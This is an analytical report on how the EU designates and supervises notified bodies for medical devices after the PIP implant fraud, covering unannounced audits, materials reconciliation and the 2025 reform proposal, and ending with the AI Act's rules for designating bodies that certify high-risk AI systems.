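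By April 2014 teams had also carried out five compulsory joint assessments under the 2013 regulation. One ended with the rejection of a new applicant. The Commission expected about 20 joint assessments that year.

None of the three common problems was a failure to detect fraud. Better-qualified auditors might have asked PIP harder questions, but the joint teams mainly checked whether a notified body had suitable staff and followed proper procedures, much as TÜV Rheinland had checked PIP.

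### From application to designation under the MDR

The EU was meanwhile negotiating a new law to replace the Directive. According to the European Parliament's *In vitro diagnostic medical devices* (2014), most member states wanted clearer designation procedures and closer cooperation, but warned against unnecessary administrative burdens.

The result was the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Its Annex VII sets requirements for a notified body's organisation, quality management, resources and assessment process. The body must have enough administrative, technical and scientific staff permanently available, as well as people with clinical expertise. Only its own employees may take the final decisions on certificates.

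Articles 35 to 50 govern designation and supervision. An Italian company that wanted to certify implants, for example, would go through these steps:

1. **Documents.** The company tells Italy's designating authority which devices and procedures it wants to handle, and sends evidence that it meets Annex VII. The authority has 30 days to check that the application is complete. It then reviews the application and sends a preliminary report to the Commission.
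2. **Joint assessment team.** Within 14 days, the Commission appoints a team, normally of three experts. It does so together with the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which the national authorities meet. One expert represents the Commission and coordinates the team, and the other two come from member states other than Italy.
3. **On-site visit.** The team has 90 days to review the documents. It then visits the company with the Italian authority, which leads the visit. They also visit subsidiaries and subcontractors where relevant, even outside the EU.
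4. **Corrective plan.** The authority lists the company's failings. The company must explain the root cause of each and say when it will put things right. The authority assesses this plan and passes it to the team, which can ask for changes.
5. **Dissenting opinions.** If the team and the authority still disagree, the team records the disagreement within 30 days of the visit, and the authority must include it in its final report.
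6. **Recommendation.** The team gives a final opinion within 21 days of receiving that report. The MDCG then has 42 days to recommend whether Italy should designate the company.
7. **Notification.** If Italy decides to designate the company, it enters the decision in NANDO, the Commission's database of notified bodies, and attaches the reports and opinions. It must justify any departure from the MDCG's recommendation. Other member states and the Commission have 28 days to object. If nobody does, the Commission publishes the notification within 42 days of receiving it, and the company can start work the day after publication.

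The fixed periods add up to about eight months. But the European Union set no deadline for the authority's preliminary report or the visit, and the time allowed for the corrective plan is agreed case by case. A weak application can therefore take much longer.

Other countries can delay a designation under this procedure but cannot block it. If one of them objects, the MDCG gives an opinion and Italy must answer it in writing. If Italy still wants to designate the company, the Commission must publish the notification within 14 days. Objecting still has some effect, since few authorities will want to defend a weak candidate against their counterparts' written opinion. But the basic weakness remains in a milder form, because one member state can still give a body access to patients in all the others.

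### Monitoring, reassessment and withdrawal

The designating authority must reassess each notified body at least once a year, including with an on-site audit. The authority's staff also observe the body's auditors at work in a manufacturer's factory. The authority reviews a sample of the body's assessments and the manufacturers' documents behind them, concentrating on high-risk devices. It must consider incident reports and follow up complaints, and it may visit the body unannounced.

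Some of these rules would have helped in the PIP case. Authorities in other countries can now question a notified body directly about a particular assessment, and it must answer within 15 days. Afssaps could have asked TÜV Rheinland about PIP in November 2009, when Afssaps received the photographs of suspicious containers, and sent a copy of the question to the German authority. An official reviewing TÜV Rheinland's reports on PIP might have noticed the recurrent deviations that the Paris judges later criticised. A review of the design dossier alone would have found nothing wrong, because the dossier described the approved gel.

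The authority and a joint team must also repeat the full assessment periodically. The MDR originally required this three years after notification and every four years after that. Medtech Insight's *European Commission Proposal To Free Up Notified Body Time* reports that the Commission later proposed extending both intervals to five years because the EU urgently needed more certification capacity. The interval is now five years. The authorities themselves are reviewed by their counterparts every three years.

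If a notified body no longer meets the requirements, the authority must suspend, restrict or withdraw its designation, depending on how serious the failure is. A suspension can last up to a year, and the authority can renew it once. The body has 10 days to tell its clients. The authority must examine how the decision affects the body's certificates, report to the Commission within three months and have the body withdraw any certificate it should not have issued.

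The EU had to provide for manufacturers that had done nothing wrong but whose notified body lost its designation. Their properly issued certificates stay valid for nine months after the withdrawal if the authority in the manufacturer's country confirms that the devices raise no safety issue and another notified body takes responsibility for them. The new body must finish its own assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal.

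The Commission also has stronger powers than under the 2013 regulation. It must investigate any concerns brought to it about a notified body, and it can send in a joint team if the national authority has not resolved them. If it finds that the body no longer meets the requirements and the member state does not act, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the designation itself.

### What stayed the same

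Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body. Article 53 of the MDR allows a manufacturer to apply to a body "of its choice", in almost the same words as the 1993 Directive, and again requires the body to be free from financial pressure. The commercial relationship between PIP and TÜV Rheinland would therefore still be lawful if the French subsidiary met the rules on independence.

The EU has made it harder for manufacturers to hide a refusal. A manufacturer applying to a notified body must disclose any earlier application that another body refused or that the manufacturer withdrew before a decision. Notified bodies must also enter refusals and withdrawn applications in a shared electronic system. But this system is part of Eudamed, the EU's device database, which has been delayed. The European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025) acknowledges that the delays have forced the Commission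 to introduce Eudamed's modules gradually.

Notified bodies must also publish their standard fees, which helps manufacturers compare prices but does not stop them from choosing the most lenient body.

### Fewer notified bodies and a longer transition

The EU had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices when the Commission issued the 2013 regulation, according to AFP's *EU improves safety of implants after PIP scandal* (2013). The MDR required all of them to apply again.

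Designation went slowly at first. RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists, reported in 2020 that 24 bodies had submitted corrective plans under the MDR and its sister regulation, the IVDR, up from 13 a year earlier. Only three bodies had completed designation under the IVDR, which covers in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood).

Later figures come from a series of surveys of notified bodies by Austria's public health institute, Gesundheit Österreich (2025), and from the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

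| Date | Notified bodies | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | About 80 | The old directives |
| Spring 2023 | 39 | The MDR, the IVDR or both |
| October 2025 | 52 | The MDR, the IVDR or both |
| December 2025 | 51 | The MDR only |
| February 2026 | 53 | The MDR, the IVDR or both |

The number of notified bodies fell by about half and then partly recovered. Competent bodies could also have left because the work was no longer profitable, so the fall does not show that half of the old bodies were unfit. The number of bodies also does not measure how many devices they can assess, since a few large bodies can assess more than many small ones.

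Notified bodies nonetheless had too little capacity. The Commission describes the number of designated bodies as very low when the MDR took effect on 26 May 2021, a year later than planned because of the pandemic. Demand was high because the stricter rules required manufacturers to get new certificates even for devices that had been on sale for years. The Commission feared that important devices would disappear from hospitals.

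The EU responded by giving manufacturers more time. In 2023, it extended the MDR's transitional period to the end of 2027 for high-risk devices and the end of 2028 for medium-risk ones, subject to conditions. It extended the IVDR's transitional periods in 2022 and again in 2024, and the last of them now ends in December 2029.

Slow designation thus delayed the protection that the reform was meant to provide. Some high-risk devices certified under the old Directive can stay on sale for more than 17 years after inspectors discovered PIP's fraud. The Commission also blamed the delay on manufacturers' lack of preparation, which each extension may have made worse by rewarding companies that had waited.

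Because notified bodies are scarce, one with a long queue of applicants has less reason to fear losing a client, which weakens the commercial pressure to be lenient. But an authority may hesitate to withdraw a body's designation if its clients have nowhere else to go.

### The 2025 evaluation and its critics

The European Commission had until May 2027 to evaluate the MDR, but it brought the work forward to 2024 because of these problems. It published its *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* in December 2025, together with a proposal to amend the law.

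According to the proposal, stricter rules on designation and oversight had strengthened the system, and patients were starting to benefit from safer devices. But compliance costs were high and often disproportionate, and manufacturers were withdrawing some niche products or introducing fewer new ones. The Commission partly blamed the designation process, which it described as slow and fragmented. This reduced capacity and left oversight inconsistent, which led notified bodies to assess devices differently.

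The Commission had better evidence of the law's costs than of its benefits. It estimated that its proposed changes would save more than €3 billion a year, but acknowledged that gaps in the clinical evidence made it harder to show whether the law was achieving its safety aims. It also chose not to carry out a formal impact assessment, partly for reasons of time. Of the 427 submissions it received on the planned revision in autumn 2025, about 61 percent came from companies and business associations and one came from a consumer organisation. Patients who benefit from strict certification therefore had little say in the consultation, though this does not make the complaints about cost wrong.

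The BioMed Alliance (2025), which represents European medical societies, agreed that assessments often took too long. But it also said that many high-risk devices still reached the market without enough clinical evidence, and that too little of the evidence was public. If both criticisms are right, the delays did not always make assessments more thorough, and faster procedures alone would not make devices safer.

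In Medtech Insight's *Why Notified Bodies Are Now The Focus Of Centralized Oversight Efforts*, the lawyer Erik Vollebregt calls for closer regulation of the market for notified bodies' services and additional checks on the bodies themselves, because they exercise authority delegated by the state. The notified bodies also wanted changes. In 2025 they set up joint task forces on six subjects, including designation and recertification, according to their European association (Team-NB, 2025).

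Notified bodies still worked differently after years of joint assessments. The preamble to the European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation laying down certain uniform quality management and procedural requirements* (2026) states that their practices "diverge significantly". When renewing certificates, some bodies checked a few documents, while others almost repeated the original assessment.

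The draft would give a notified body 30 days to review an application and sign a contract, 120 days to audit the quality management system, 90 days to assess the product and 20 days to issue the certificate. The audit and the product assessment would normally run in parallel, so the procedure would take at most 170 days, not counting pauses while the manufacturer answers questions. Each body would also have to publish how long the procedure took and how its final charges compared with its quotations.

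These limits should help manufacturers plan, but they address only assessments that take too long. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's design in 2004, 19 days after receiving it, and the draft's time limits would not have prevented that. Publishing figures on speed and cost could encourage notified bodies to compete on both, unless authorities also publish comparable information on the quality of the bodies' work.

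### The proposal to change designation and monitoring

The December 2025 proposal would keep national designating authorities but give the Commission and other member states more influence over them. It needs the approval of the European Parliament and the Council. The main changes to designation and monitoring are as follows:

| | MDR now | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of an applicant | National authority leads the visit and writes the final report | Joint team, including the national authority, does both under a Commission coordinator |
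| Final say on a disputed designation | National authority | Commission |
| Yearly audit on the notified body's premises | Compulsory | Only where necessary |
| Outside experts in routine supervision | At the full reassessment every five years | At least every two years |
| Full reassessment | Every five years | Abolished |
| Review of national authorities by their counterparts | Every three years | No longer compulsory |

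The change to disputed designations matters most for the weakness that the 2013 reform set out to repair, because it stopped one country from insisting on a candidate that the others considered unfit. A member state could designate a body only if the MDCG recommended it or the Commission approved it. If the national authority and the MDCG could not agree, either could refer the case to the Commission, which would have 180 days to decide.

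The procedure should also be quicker, because the joint team would write a single report. At present the national authority writes its own and the team then comments on it. Members of the team who disagreed could ask the MDCG for its view, which it would have to give within 60 days.

The European Commission argues that regular visits from joint teams would make the five-yearly reassessment of notified bodies unnecessary. A joint team would take part in the annual assessment at least every second year. It would consist of the national authority and normally two outside experts, at least one of them from the Commission. Outsiders would therefore examine each body at least five times in ten years instead of twice. This should make it harder for an authority to grow too comfortable with a body it has supervised for years.

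But these examinations could be much less thorough than a full reassessment. Under the draft proposal, even the joint team would have to visit the notified body only "where necessary", so it could do much of the work from documents. Authorities would still have to watch auditors at work in factories and could make unannounced visits to notified bodies, but the proposal would limit unannounced audits of manufacturers to cases of suspicion.

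The joint teams would also need many more experts. Assessing each of the 51 bodies under the MDR every two years would mean about 25 assessments a year, as many as the voluntary programme carried out in nearly two years. The Commission wants notified bodies to pay fees to cover the cost of the experts, and national experts on its list would have to commit to taking part. If countries could not spare enough qualified people, the visits might become a formality.

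Manufacturers would still choose and pay their notified body, but the Commission could set the level and structure of its fees. The Commission wants to make fees predictable and prevent excessive ones, which is not why witnesses at the French Senate inquiry suggested a uniform tariff. Notified bodies would have to charge very small manufacturers at least 50 percent less and other small ones at least 25 percent less. A fixed tariff would reduce competition on price, but a manufacturer could still prefer the body that scrutinized it least.

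Another change might add to the pressure on strict notified bodies. A manufacturer could take a dispute with its notified body to the designating authority, which would have to decide within 90 days and consider such disputes when monitoring the body. This would protect manufacturers from unreasonable demands and delays. The notified body could use the procedure too, but a patient or surgeon who thought the body had been too lenient would have no right to a decision.

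## Unannounced audits and product sampling after PIP

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments performed* (2013) gave notified bodies guidance on product assessments, quality system audits and unannounced audits. The Commission issued it on the same day it adopted the regulation on designating those bodies. According to the recommendation's preamble, there was no "established practice" for unannounced audits, so TÜV Rheinland was probably not unusual in always making an appointment with PIP.

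The Recommendation created no new rights or obligations, and unannounced visits remained optional under the Directive. But the Commission asked member states to consider whether a notified body was ready to make such visits when deciding on its designation, so a body that refused put its business at risk. *Unannounced Audit*, a notice from the British notified body BSI, reports that the British regulator expected the visits to begin in the first half of 2014.

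### What the auditors were supposed to do

The Commission recommended that notified bodies carry out unannounced audits at least once every three years, at unpredictable times and in addition to the regular audits. They were to audit more often if the devices carried a high risk, if devices of that type often failed to comply, or if specific information gave grounds for suspicion. Breast implants, as class III devices, would have qualified for more frequent audits because of their risk alone. Each unannounced audit was to last at least one day and involve at least two auditors.

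The auditors were to take a recently made device, preferably straight from the production line, check it against the technical documentation and trace its critical materials. If they could not tell from the documents whether the device complied, they were to test it. They also had to compare what the factory was making that day with its written procedures. PIP would have struggled with this comparison because it had no written procedure for mixing its own gel. Finally, the auditors were to look more closely at two or more critical processes, such as purchasing or sterilisation, including one that was likely to go wrong and one that was especially important for safety.

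A notified body that had approved a device's design, as TÜV Rheinland had, was also supposed to test samples of at least three device types from the end of the production line or the warehouse. Testing several types would have been useful from 2006, when PIP was putting the approved gel in its microtextured and asymmetrical models and its own gel in the smooth and textured ones. If these counted as four types, any three would have included at least one with the unapproved gel, which a single sample could easily have missed.

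However, the guidance on testing had a weakness. The test was to follow the manufacturer's own procedure, once the notified body had validated it, and the manufacturer could run the test while the auditors watched. PIP's shells met the standard for resistance to fatigue, so a fatigue test would have found nothing wrong. The auditors would have needed a chemical test of the gel to expose the fraud.

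The Commission also wanted auditors to have access to suppliers. They could visit a "crucial supplier" or "critical subcontractor" instead of the manufacturer, or in addition to it, if that was likely to be more effective. Notified bodies were not to sign a contract unless they had access to all such sites, however long the supply chain. Packaging Digest (2015), a trade magazine, explained these rules to the packaging industry. In PIP's case, the obvious supplier to visit was Nusil, whose delivery records would have shown how little approved gel PIP was buying. The distributors of the industrial oils would not have been on any list of suppliers, because PIP did not declare them.

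Some of the advice dealt with practical obstacles. An auditor who needs a visa cannot easily arrive unannounced, so the manufacturer was to provide an invitation with the dates left blank. It was also to tell the notified body when it would not be making the certified devices, to prevent wasted trips. The notified body should be able to end the contract if it lost unannounced access. The manufacturer was to pay for the visit, including the sampled devices, the tests and any security for the auditors.

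In a 2014 consensus document, a group of notified bodies proposed estimating how often to make unannounced audits from the device's risk class and the results of regular inspections (NBRG, 2015). Under this method, the risk class of PIP's implants would have increased the frequency, but PIP's inspection results would have reduced it, because TÜV Rheinland had found the company's quality system compliant at every surveillance audit.

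### What the MDR made compulsory

The European Union turned much of this guidance into binding law in Annex IX of the MDR. Section 3.3 requires a surveillance audit at least every 12 months, so TÜV Rheinland could no longer skip a year as it did in 2005 and 2008. Section 3.4 requires unannounced audits at random, at least once every five years. The notified body must plan these audits without disclosing the plan to the manufacturer, and can combine them with a surveillance audit. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, points out that a manufacturer with a full quality management system must expect unannounced audits regardless of how its regular audits go.

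The maximum interval between unannounced audits is two years longer than the Commission recommended in 2013, but the rules on testing are stricter. During each audit, the notified body must test an adequate sample of finished devices or of material from the manufacturing process, and it must decide beforehand how to choose and test the sample. The body takes devices from the market instead of, or in addition to, this sampling. If a sample does not match the approved design, the body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate.

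| Measure | 2013 Recommendation | MDR, Annex IX | What it could have exposed at PIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced audit | At least every three years | At least every five years | Containers of industrial gel that staff removed before announced audits |
| Auditors and duration | At least two auditors for one day | No fixed minimum; a lead auditor normally stays no more than three years in a row | Auditors growing too close to the company |
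| Visits to suppliers | Instead of or in addition to the manufacturer | Where appropriate | Low deliveries of Nusil gel |
| Samples from the factory | Check compulsory, laboratory test if necessary | Test compulsory | The wrong gel in finished implants |
| Samples from the market | Mainly if sampling at the factory is impossible | Instead of or in addition to factory samples | The wrong gel, even if the factory had prepared "clean" implants for auditors |
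| Materials reconciliation | Where swapping raw materials could cause risks | For class III, where appropriate | Too little approved gel for the number of implants |

PIP would have found it especially hard to manipulate samples taken from the market. It could choose what was on the production line when auditors came, but not which implants were already in a distributor's warehouse or a hospital.

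There are few figures on how many unannounced audits notified bodies have made, how often they found serious problems, or how many certificates they suspended. The PIP scandal doesn't show how well such audits work, because TÜV Rheinland never made an unannounced visit there. The case for them therefore rests mostly on reasoning about how a dishonest manufacturer behaves.

### Counting the gel

Materials reconciliation compares the amount of raw material bought with the amount that the finished products should contain. In 2013 the Commission recommended it as part of the ordinary assessment of a quality system, wherever a manufacturer could cause risks by substituting one raw material for another. Section 3.5 of Annex IX now requires surveillance of class III devices to include a test of the approved materials essential to the device and, "where appropriate", this check on quantities.

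An invented example shows how the check works. A company makes 100,000 implants in a year, each containing an average of 300 grams of gel, so it needs 30,000 kilograms. Its records show that it bought 7,500 kilograms of the approved gel. That is enough for 25,000 implants, a quarter of its output, so most of the remaining 75,000 must contain something else.

The auditor first has to rule out innocent explanations. The calculation assumes that all the implants are supposed to contain this gel, that the average weight is right, and that the company had as much gel in stock at the end of the year as at the start. Waste would make the gap larger, since the company would then need more than 30,000 kilograms. Stock left over from the previous year could explain the gap, but it would have to be 22,500 kilograms, three times the year's purchases. An auditor could ask to see that stock, or the records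 of when it arrived.

A gap of 75 percent is easy to find, but if stocks, waste and fill weights are uncertain by 5 percent, a manufacturer that replaces 3 percent of its gel will pass. That fraud would also save the manufacturer much less money.

Forged purchase records could also defeat the check unless the auditor asks the supplier to confirm its deliveries. With that confirmation, the manufacturer can pass only by buying the approved gel, which is the expense the fraud was meant to avoid. It might resell the gel secretly, but this would involve more people and leave another trail. Reconciliation therefore makes this kind of fraud less profitable and easier to detect.

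Reconciling a manufacturer's books can expose fraud even when the manufacturer knows the auditors are coming. PIP's purchases of Nusil gel had fallen to nothing in 2004, and according to the French courts, TÜV Rheinland's auditors could have seen this at an announced audit. Reconciliation and unannounced visits complement each other because a fraudulent manufacturer would have to both falsify its books and keep evidence of the fraud out of its factory.

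### How much difference surprise makes

A second invented example compares announced and unannounced audits. A manufacturer keeps up a fraud for nine years. Each unannounced audit has a 50 percent chance of exposing it, and each announced audit has a 2 percent chance. These chances stay the same throughout, regardless of how earlier audits turned out.

If each audit has probability *p* of detecting the fraud, the chance that all *n* audits miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one detects it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

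| Audits in nine years | Chance per audit | Chance of catching the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 3 unannounced (one every three years) | 50% | 87.5% |
| 2 unannounced (one every five years) | 50% | 75% |
| 1 unannounced (one every five years) | 50% | 50% |
| 9 announced (one a year) | 2% | About 17% |

If audits take place every five years and the fraud begins at a random point between two of them, two audits fall within the nine years in 80 percent of cases and one in the other 20 percent. The average chance of detection is then 70 percent.

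Audits that eventually catch a fraud may still catch it late. If the three unannounced audits take place in the middle of each three-year period, the fraud lasts almost four years on average, long enough for the manufacturer to sell many implants. With only the yearly announced audits, it lasts more than eight years.

The independence assumption overstates how many frauds repeated audits of either kind would catch. Some frauds may be hidden so well that no visit would reveal them, for example if the manufacturer mixes the gel at a secret second site. If unannounced audits always catch half of all frauds and never catch the other half, three audits catch 50 percent, the same as one. Announced audits have the same problem, since a trick that works once will probably work again the following year.

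Nobody has measured the 50 percent chance that an unannounced audit would catch the fraud, or the 2 percent chance for an announced one. French health authorities doubted that an unannounced inspection would have exposed PIP, while the Toulon and Aix judges were certain that it would have. The 50 percent is a compromise between these views. The criminal courts dated the start of the fraud to October 2002. All six announced audits after that missed it, which fits a 2 percent chance per audit but would also be unsurprising at 10 percent. At 10 percent each, nine announced audits would together have a 61 percent chance of catching the fraud.

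Unannounced audits can have the advantage even if each has much less than a 50 percent chance of detecting fraud. If each announced audit has a 2 percent chance, three unannounced audits need only about a 6 percent chance each to do as well as nine announced ones.

### The proposal to require a cause

The Commission's December 2025 proposal, COM(2025) 1023, would abolish routine unannounced audits. Notified bodies could audit without notice only "for cause", when specific information suggests a problem. It would also allow audits to be done remotely and surveillance to take place every two years instead of every year.

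The European Commission presented these changes as part of a package to make the rules on devices simpler and less burdensome. Its argument about cost has some merit. Most manufacturers are honest, but they have to pay for unannounced audits too. If one manufacturer in a thousand were hiding a fraud (again an invented figure) and each audit had a 50 percent chance of exposing it, notified bodies would make about 2,000 audits for every fraud they found. Auditors are also scarce, and visits to well-run factories take them away from assessing devices that hospitals are waiting for.

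But this calculation leaves out deterrence. Some manufacturers may refrain from fraud because an auditor could arrive on any working day, and those cases would not appear in audit statistics. Unannounced visits can also reveal careless production in companies that intend no fraud.

According to the Council of the European Union (2026), no impact assessment was carried out because the proposal did not change the core elements of the existing law. That claim is hard to accept for unannounced audits of class III manufacturers, which the Directive left optional and the EU made compulsory after PIP. The Council also pointed to the proposal's stronger supervision of notified bodies. Such supervision can reveal a badly run certifier, but an official who observes an announced audit, like the auditors, sees the factory only after the manufacturer has had time to prepare it.

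In the second invented example, a manufacturer that aroused no suspicion would face no unannounced audits under the proposal. If its notified body held announced audits every two years, there would be four or five in nine years, with a combined 8 to 10 percent chance of catching the fraud.

More thorough announced audits could make up for much of this. If a careful materials reconciliation raised the chance of detection to 30 percent per audit, four audits would have a 76 percent chance of catching the fraud. Auditors could even do part of the work remotely, because they can read a purchasing ledger on a screen. But remote auditors could not count the stock themselves, take an implant from the line without the manufacturer's help, or come across something like the six containers of industrial silicone that Afssaps inspectors found along an outside wall.

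### What notified bodies want

The strongest public opposition has come from the notified bodies. Four of their associations wrote an open letter to members of the European Parliament and the Council. ZWP online (2026) names them as TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's TÜV companies; IG-NB, the German notified bodies' group; Team-NB, the notified bodies' European association; and the TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies worldwide. In TÜV-Verband's July 2026 press release *Medizinprodukte*, managing director Joachim Bühler said that the Commission was largely giving up the precautionary principle. He warned that safety defects would often come to light only after a suspicion arose or people had been harmed.

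Bühler's warning describes the PIP case well, but it comes from an industry that sells audits, and the same press release says the reform endangers the notified bodies' economic base. Notified bodies are paid for unannounced audits, yearly surveillance and recertification. This financial interest doesn't make the associations' argument wrong, but it gives them little reason to look for cheaper ways to achieve the same safety.

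Their position is also awkward for TÜV Rheinland, a member of TÜV-Verband. In court, it argued that the fraud was undetectable and rejected the claim that an unannounced visit would have exposed it, calling that a bare assertion. If frauds like PIP's were generally undetectable, the Commission would give up very little by abolishing routine unannounced audits. The two positions are compatible only if such audits are valuable mainly for catching lesser deceptions or as a deterrent.

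Team-NB has also proposed an alternative, which it calls risk-adaptive surveillance. Its draft amendments for diagnostics (Team-NB, 2026) would make surveillance proportionate and jointly adapt the rules on regular audits, unannounced audits, sample testing and the review of technical documentation. Notified bodies would have to set out the system in documented procedures. The draft also adds a legal definition of "for-cause" because the Commission's proposal uses the term repeatedly.

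A proportionate system could concentrate auditors where they are most useful, and check makers of breast implants more closely than makers of spectacles. But its success depends largely on what counts as low risk. If a manufacturer can earn lighter checks through years of good audit results, a manufacturer that deceives its auditors can earn them too. PIP received its first certificate in October 1997, and six years later its audits had all been favourable. Risk-adaptive surveillance would be safer if a good record could reduce the number of announced audits but not remove the random ones, or if only tests of samples chosen by the auditors counted towards the record.

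### Manufacturers, consumers and patients

MedTech Europe (2026), the manufacturers' association, denies that the proposal would remove essential checks. It argues that the core of the system would remain, including annual surveillance, approval of device changes before they take effect, continuous reporting and targeted reviews of technical documentation. It says notified bodies would adapt their scrutiny to the risk, the manufacturer's compliance history and signals from devices already in use, partly through unannounced audits.

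A regulator with good information could reasonably work this way, but manufacturers produce much of that information themselves. PIP had a good compliance history because it deceived its auditors, and its complaint figures reached the French authorities with its own explanation of them. A for-cause system relies more heavily on this kind of information than one with random visits, so it needs better information.

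BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, therefore objects to the proposal that notified bodies should need a cause to make unannounced audits. It also wants manufacturers to update their periodic safety reports, which summarise what they have learned from devices in use, more often than the Commission proposes, and it asks member states to make it easier for consumers to report incidents. If notified bodies have to wait for evidence before making an unannounced audit, less frequent safety reports will make them wait longer.

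Patients also have an interest in keeping devices on the market. The European Patients Forum, an umbrella group of patient organisations, welcomed the reform in *EPF's position on the European Commission's proposal for regulations to simplify rules* (2026) as a way to prevent devices from becoming unavailable, though it also saw room for improvement. Somebody who depends on a device that only one company makes may have more to fear from its withdrawal than from a missed factory visit. That is a good argument for faster assessments and special rules for rare devices, but a weaker one for ending surprise visits to large manufacturers of common implants.

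### The committee vote of 3 December 2026

The European Parliament gave the proposal to its public health committee and appointed Oliver Schenk, a German Christian Democrat, as rapporteur, the member who guides it through Parliament. The committee voted on 3 December 2026. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the committee kept most of the Commission's proposal but made some changes.

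The for-cause restriction probably survived the vote. In a statement the same day, TÜV-Verband said that the committee had missed an opportunity to improve patient safety, and it warned of new risks from fewer independent checks. The association is unlikely to have reacted this way if the committee had restored routine unannounced audits, the first concern listed in its July press release. But this is an inference from the statement, and the committee may have softened the restriction without removing it.

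The vote did not change the law, because Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a common text. Until a new regulation applies, notified bodies must continue to make unannounced audits at least once every five years.

### Would PIP have given cause?

The Commission's proposal resembles the rule in *Schmitt*, which required a notified body to go beyond its routine checks only if there was evidence of a problem. Courts have applied that rule to PIP, so their judgments give some idea of how a for-cause system would have worked.

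The German and French courts disagree by more than two years, and perhaps by four, about when TÜV Rheinland had cause to investigate PIP. On the facts before it, Germany's highest civil court saw no reason to investigate before December 2008. France's highest court held that PIP's purchases of Nusil gel already justified an unannounced visit before September 2006, and its reasoning points to the audit of November 2004. If "cause" includes what an attentive auditor would have noticed in the records, TÜV Rheinland had cause in 2004.

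In practice TÜV Rheinland would probably not have acted then. Its auditors looked at the purchasing department that November and reported nothing unusual. In September 2007 they again found the company compliant, in a year when PIP's reported ruptures more than tripled. A rule that allows unannounced audits only when auditors suspect a problem would not have helped, because these auditors did not suspect one.

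The first evidence that would meet almost any definition of cause for an audit was the set of photographs of suspicious containers that Afssaps received in November 2009. If Afssaps had passed them on, TÜV Rheinland could have carried out a for-cause audit within days. But this would have exposed the fraud less than four months earlier, after it had gone on for seven years.

Routine unannounced audits would have come earlier, but they might not have succeeded. If the count starts in October 2002, a notified body following the 2013 Recommendation would have made its first unannounced audit by October 2005, and one following the MDR's minimum would have done so by October 2007.

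A for-cause system could do better than this if the law listed events that automatically justify an unannounced audit, instead of leaving the decision to the auditor. Two obvious candidates are an unexplained gap between materials and output, and a sharp rise in complaints. PIP would have met the first condition in 2004 and the second in 2007. However, the first would work only if notified bodies reconciled materials with output at every surveillance audit of an implant manufacturer, and the MDR requires this only "where appropriate".

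## Rules for designating AI evaluators

The EU has extended its system of notified bodies to some artificial intelligence. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires providers, the companies that market AI systems, to get outside certification for certain "high-risk" systems before using the CE marking. No provider needs a certificate yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

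As of December 2026, the main AI evaluations with legal force in the EU are therefore those the European Commission can carry out itself on general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. Most AI evaluators (organisations outside the developer that test its systems or audit its safety practices) work under voluntary arrangements and need no licence.

### Which AI systems need a notified body

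An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of use, and Annex I lists EU product laws. A system is high-risk under Annex I only if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law already requires a third party to assess the product.

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Act, which sorts these systems as follows:

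| AI system | Does it need a notified body? |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face or emotion recognition | Yes, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications |
| The other seven areas in Annex III, such as education, employment and law enforcement | No, the provider assesses itself |
| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | Yes, if the product law requires one |
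| Products in Section B, such as cars, aircraft and now machinery | The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly |

The AI Act thus relies on notified bodies much less than medical device law does. A company whose software screens job applicants or grades exams can itself declare that the software meets the requirements. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these areas, but it must consider whether there are enough notified bodies.

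Biometric systems will all need a notified body until harmonised standards or common specifications exist. The provider may choose any body designated for the task, unless the system is for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions. In those cases, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

### How a member state designates a body

A company that wants to certify AI systems applies to the designating authority of the country where it is based. The company selects the types of system it wants to assess from a list of codes, which the Digital Omnibus added to the Act. Remote biometric identification and systems that process text have separate codes, for example, but one code covers all generative AI.

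The company can support its application with an accreditation certificate, in which a national accreditation body confirms that the company meets the Act's requirements. If it has no certificate, it must give the authority other documents that prove it meets them. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the company is accredited and two months if it is not. If any of them objects, the company cannot start work until the Commission has decided whether the designation is justified.

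At this last stage, the AI Act is stricter than the MDR, which lets a member state insist on a candidate that others consider unfit. But the Act does not require joint assessments of candidates. Other member states must rely mainly on the notification when deciding whether to object, and two weeks is a short time to find a problem that the national authority missed.

The Act also does not set how often authorities must audit the notified bodies they have designated. It requires arrangements for "regular" monitoring, whereas the MDR requires an assessment every year.

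Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It also bars the body from offering consultancy that could compromise its judgement. However, it omits a safeguard from the 1993 Medical Devices Directive, which prohibited a notified body's pay from depending on the number or results of its inspections. A success fee would probably still violate the general duty of impartiality, but an authority would have to argue that it did.

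The Act has stronger rules on refusals than the Directive had. A notified body must tell all the others when it refuses, suspends or withdraws an approval, while under the Directive it had to share information about refusals only on request. Providers must also declare that they have not submitted the same application to another notified body.

The authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw a designation if the body no longer meets the requirements or fails in its duties. If a member state does not act, the Commission can do so itself. As under the MDR, properly issued certificates can stay valid for nine months after a withdrawal if another body takes responsibility for them.

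### When the Commission chooses the body

The Digital Omnibus created a different arrangement for AI systems supervised by the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for general-purpose models. The office now also supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

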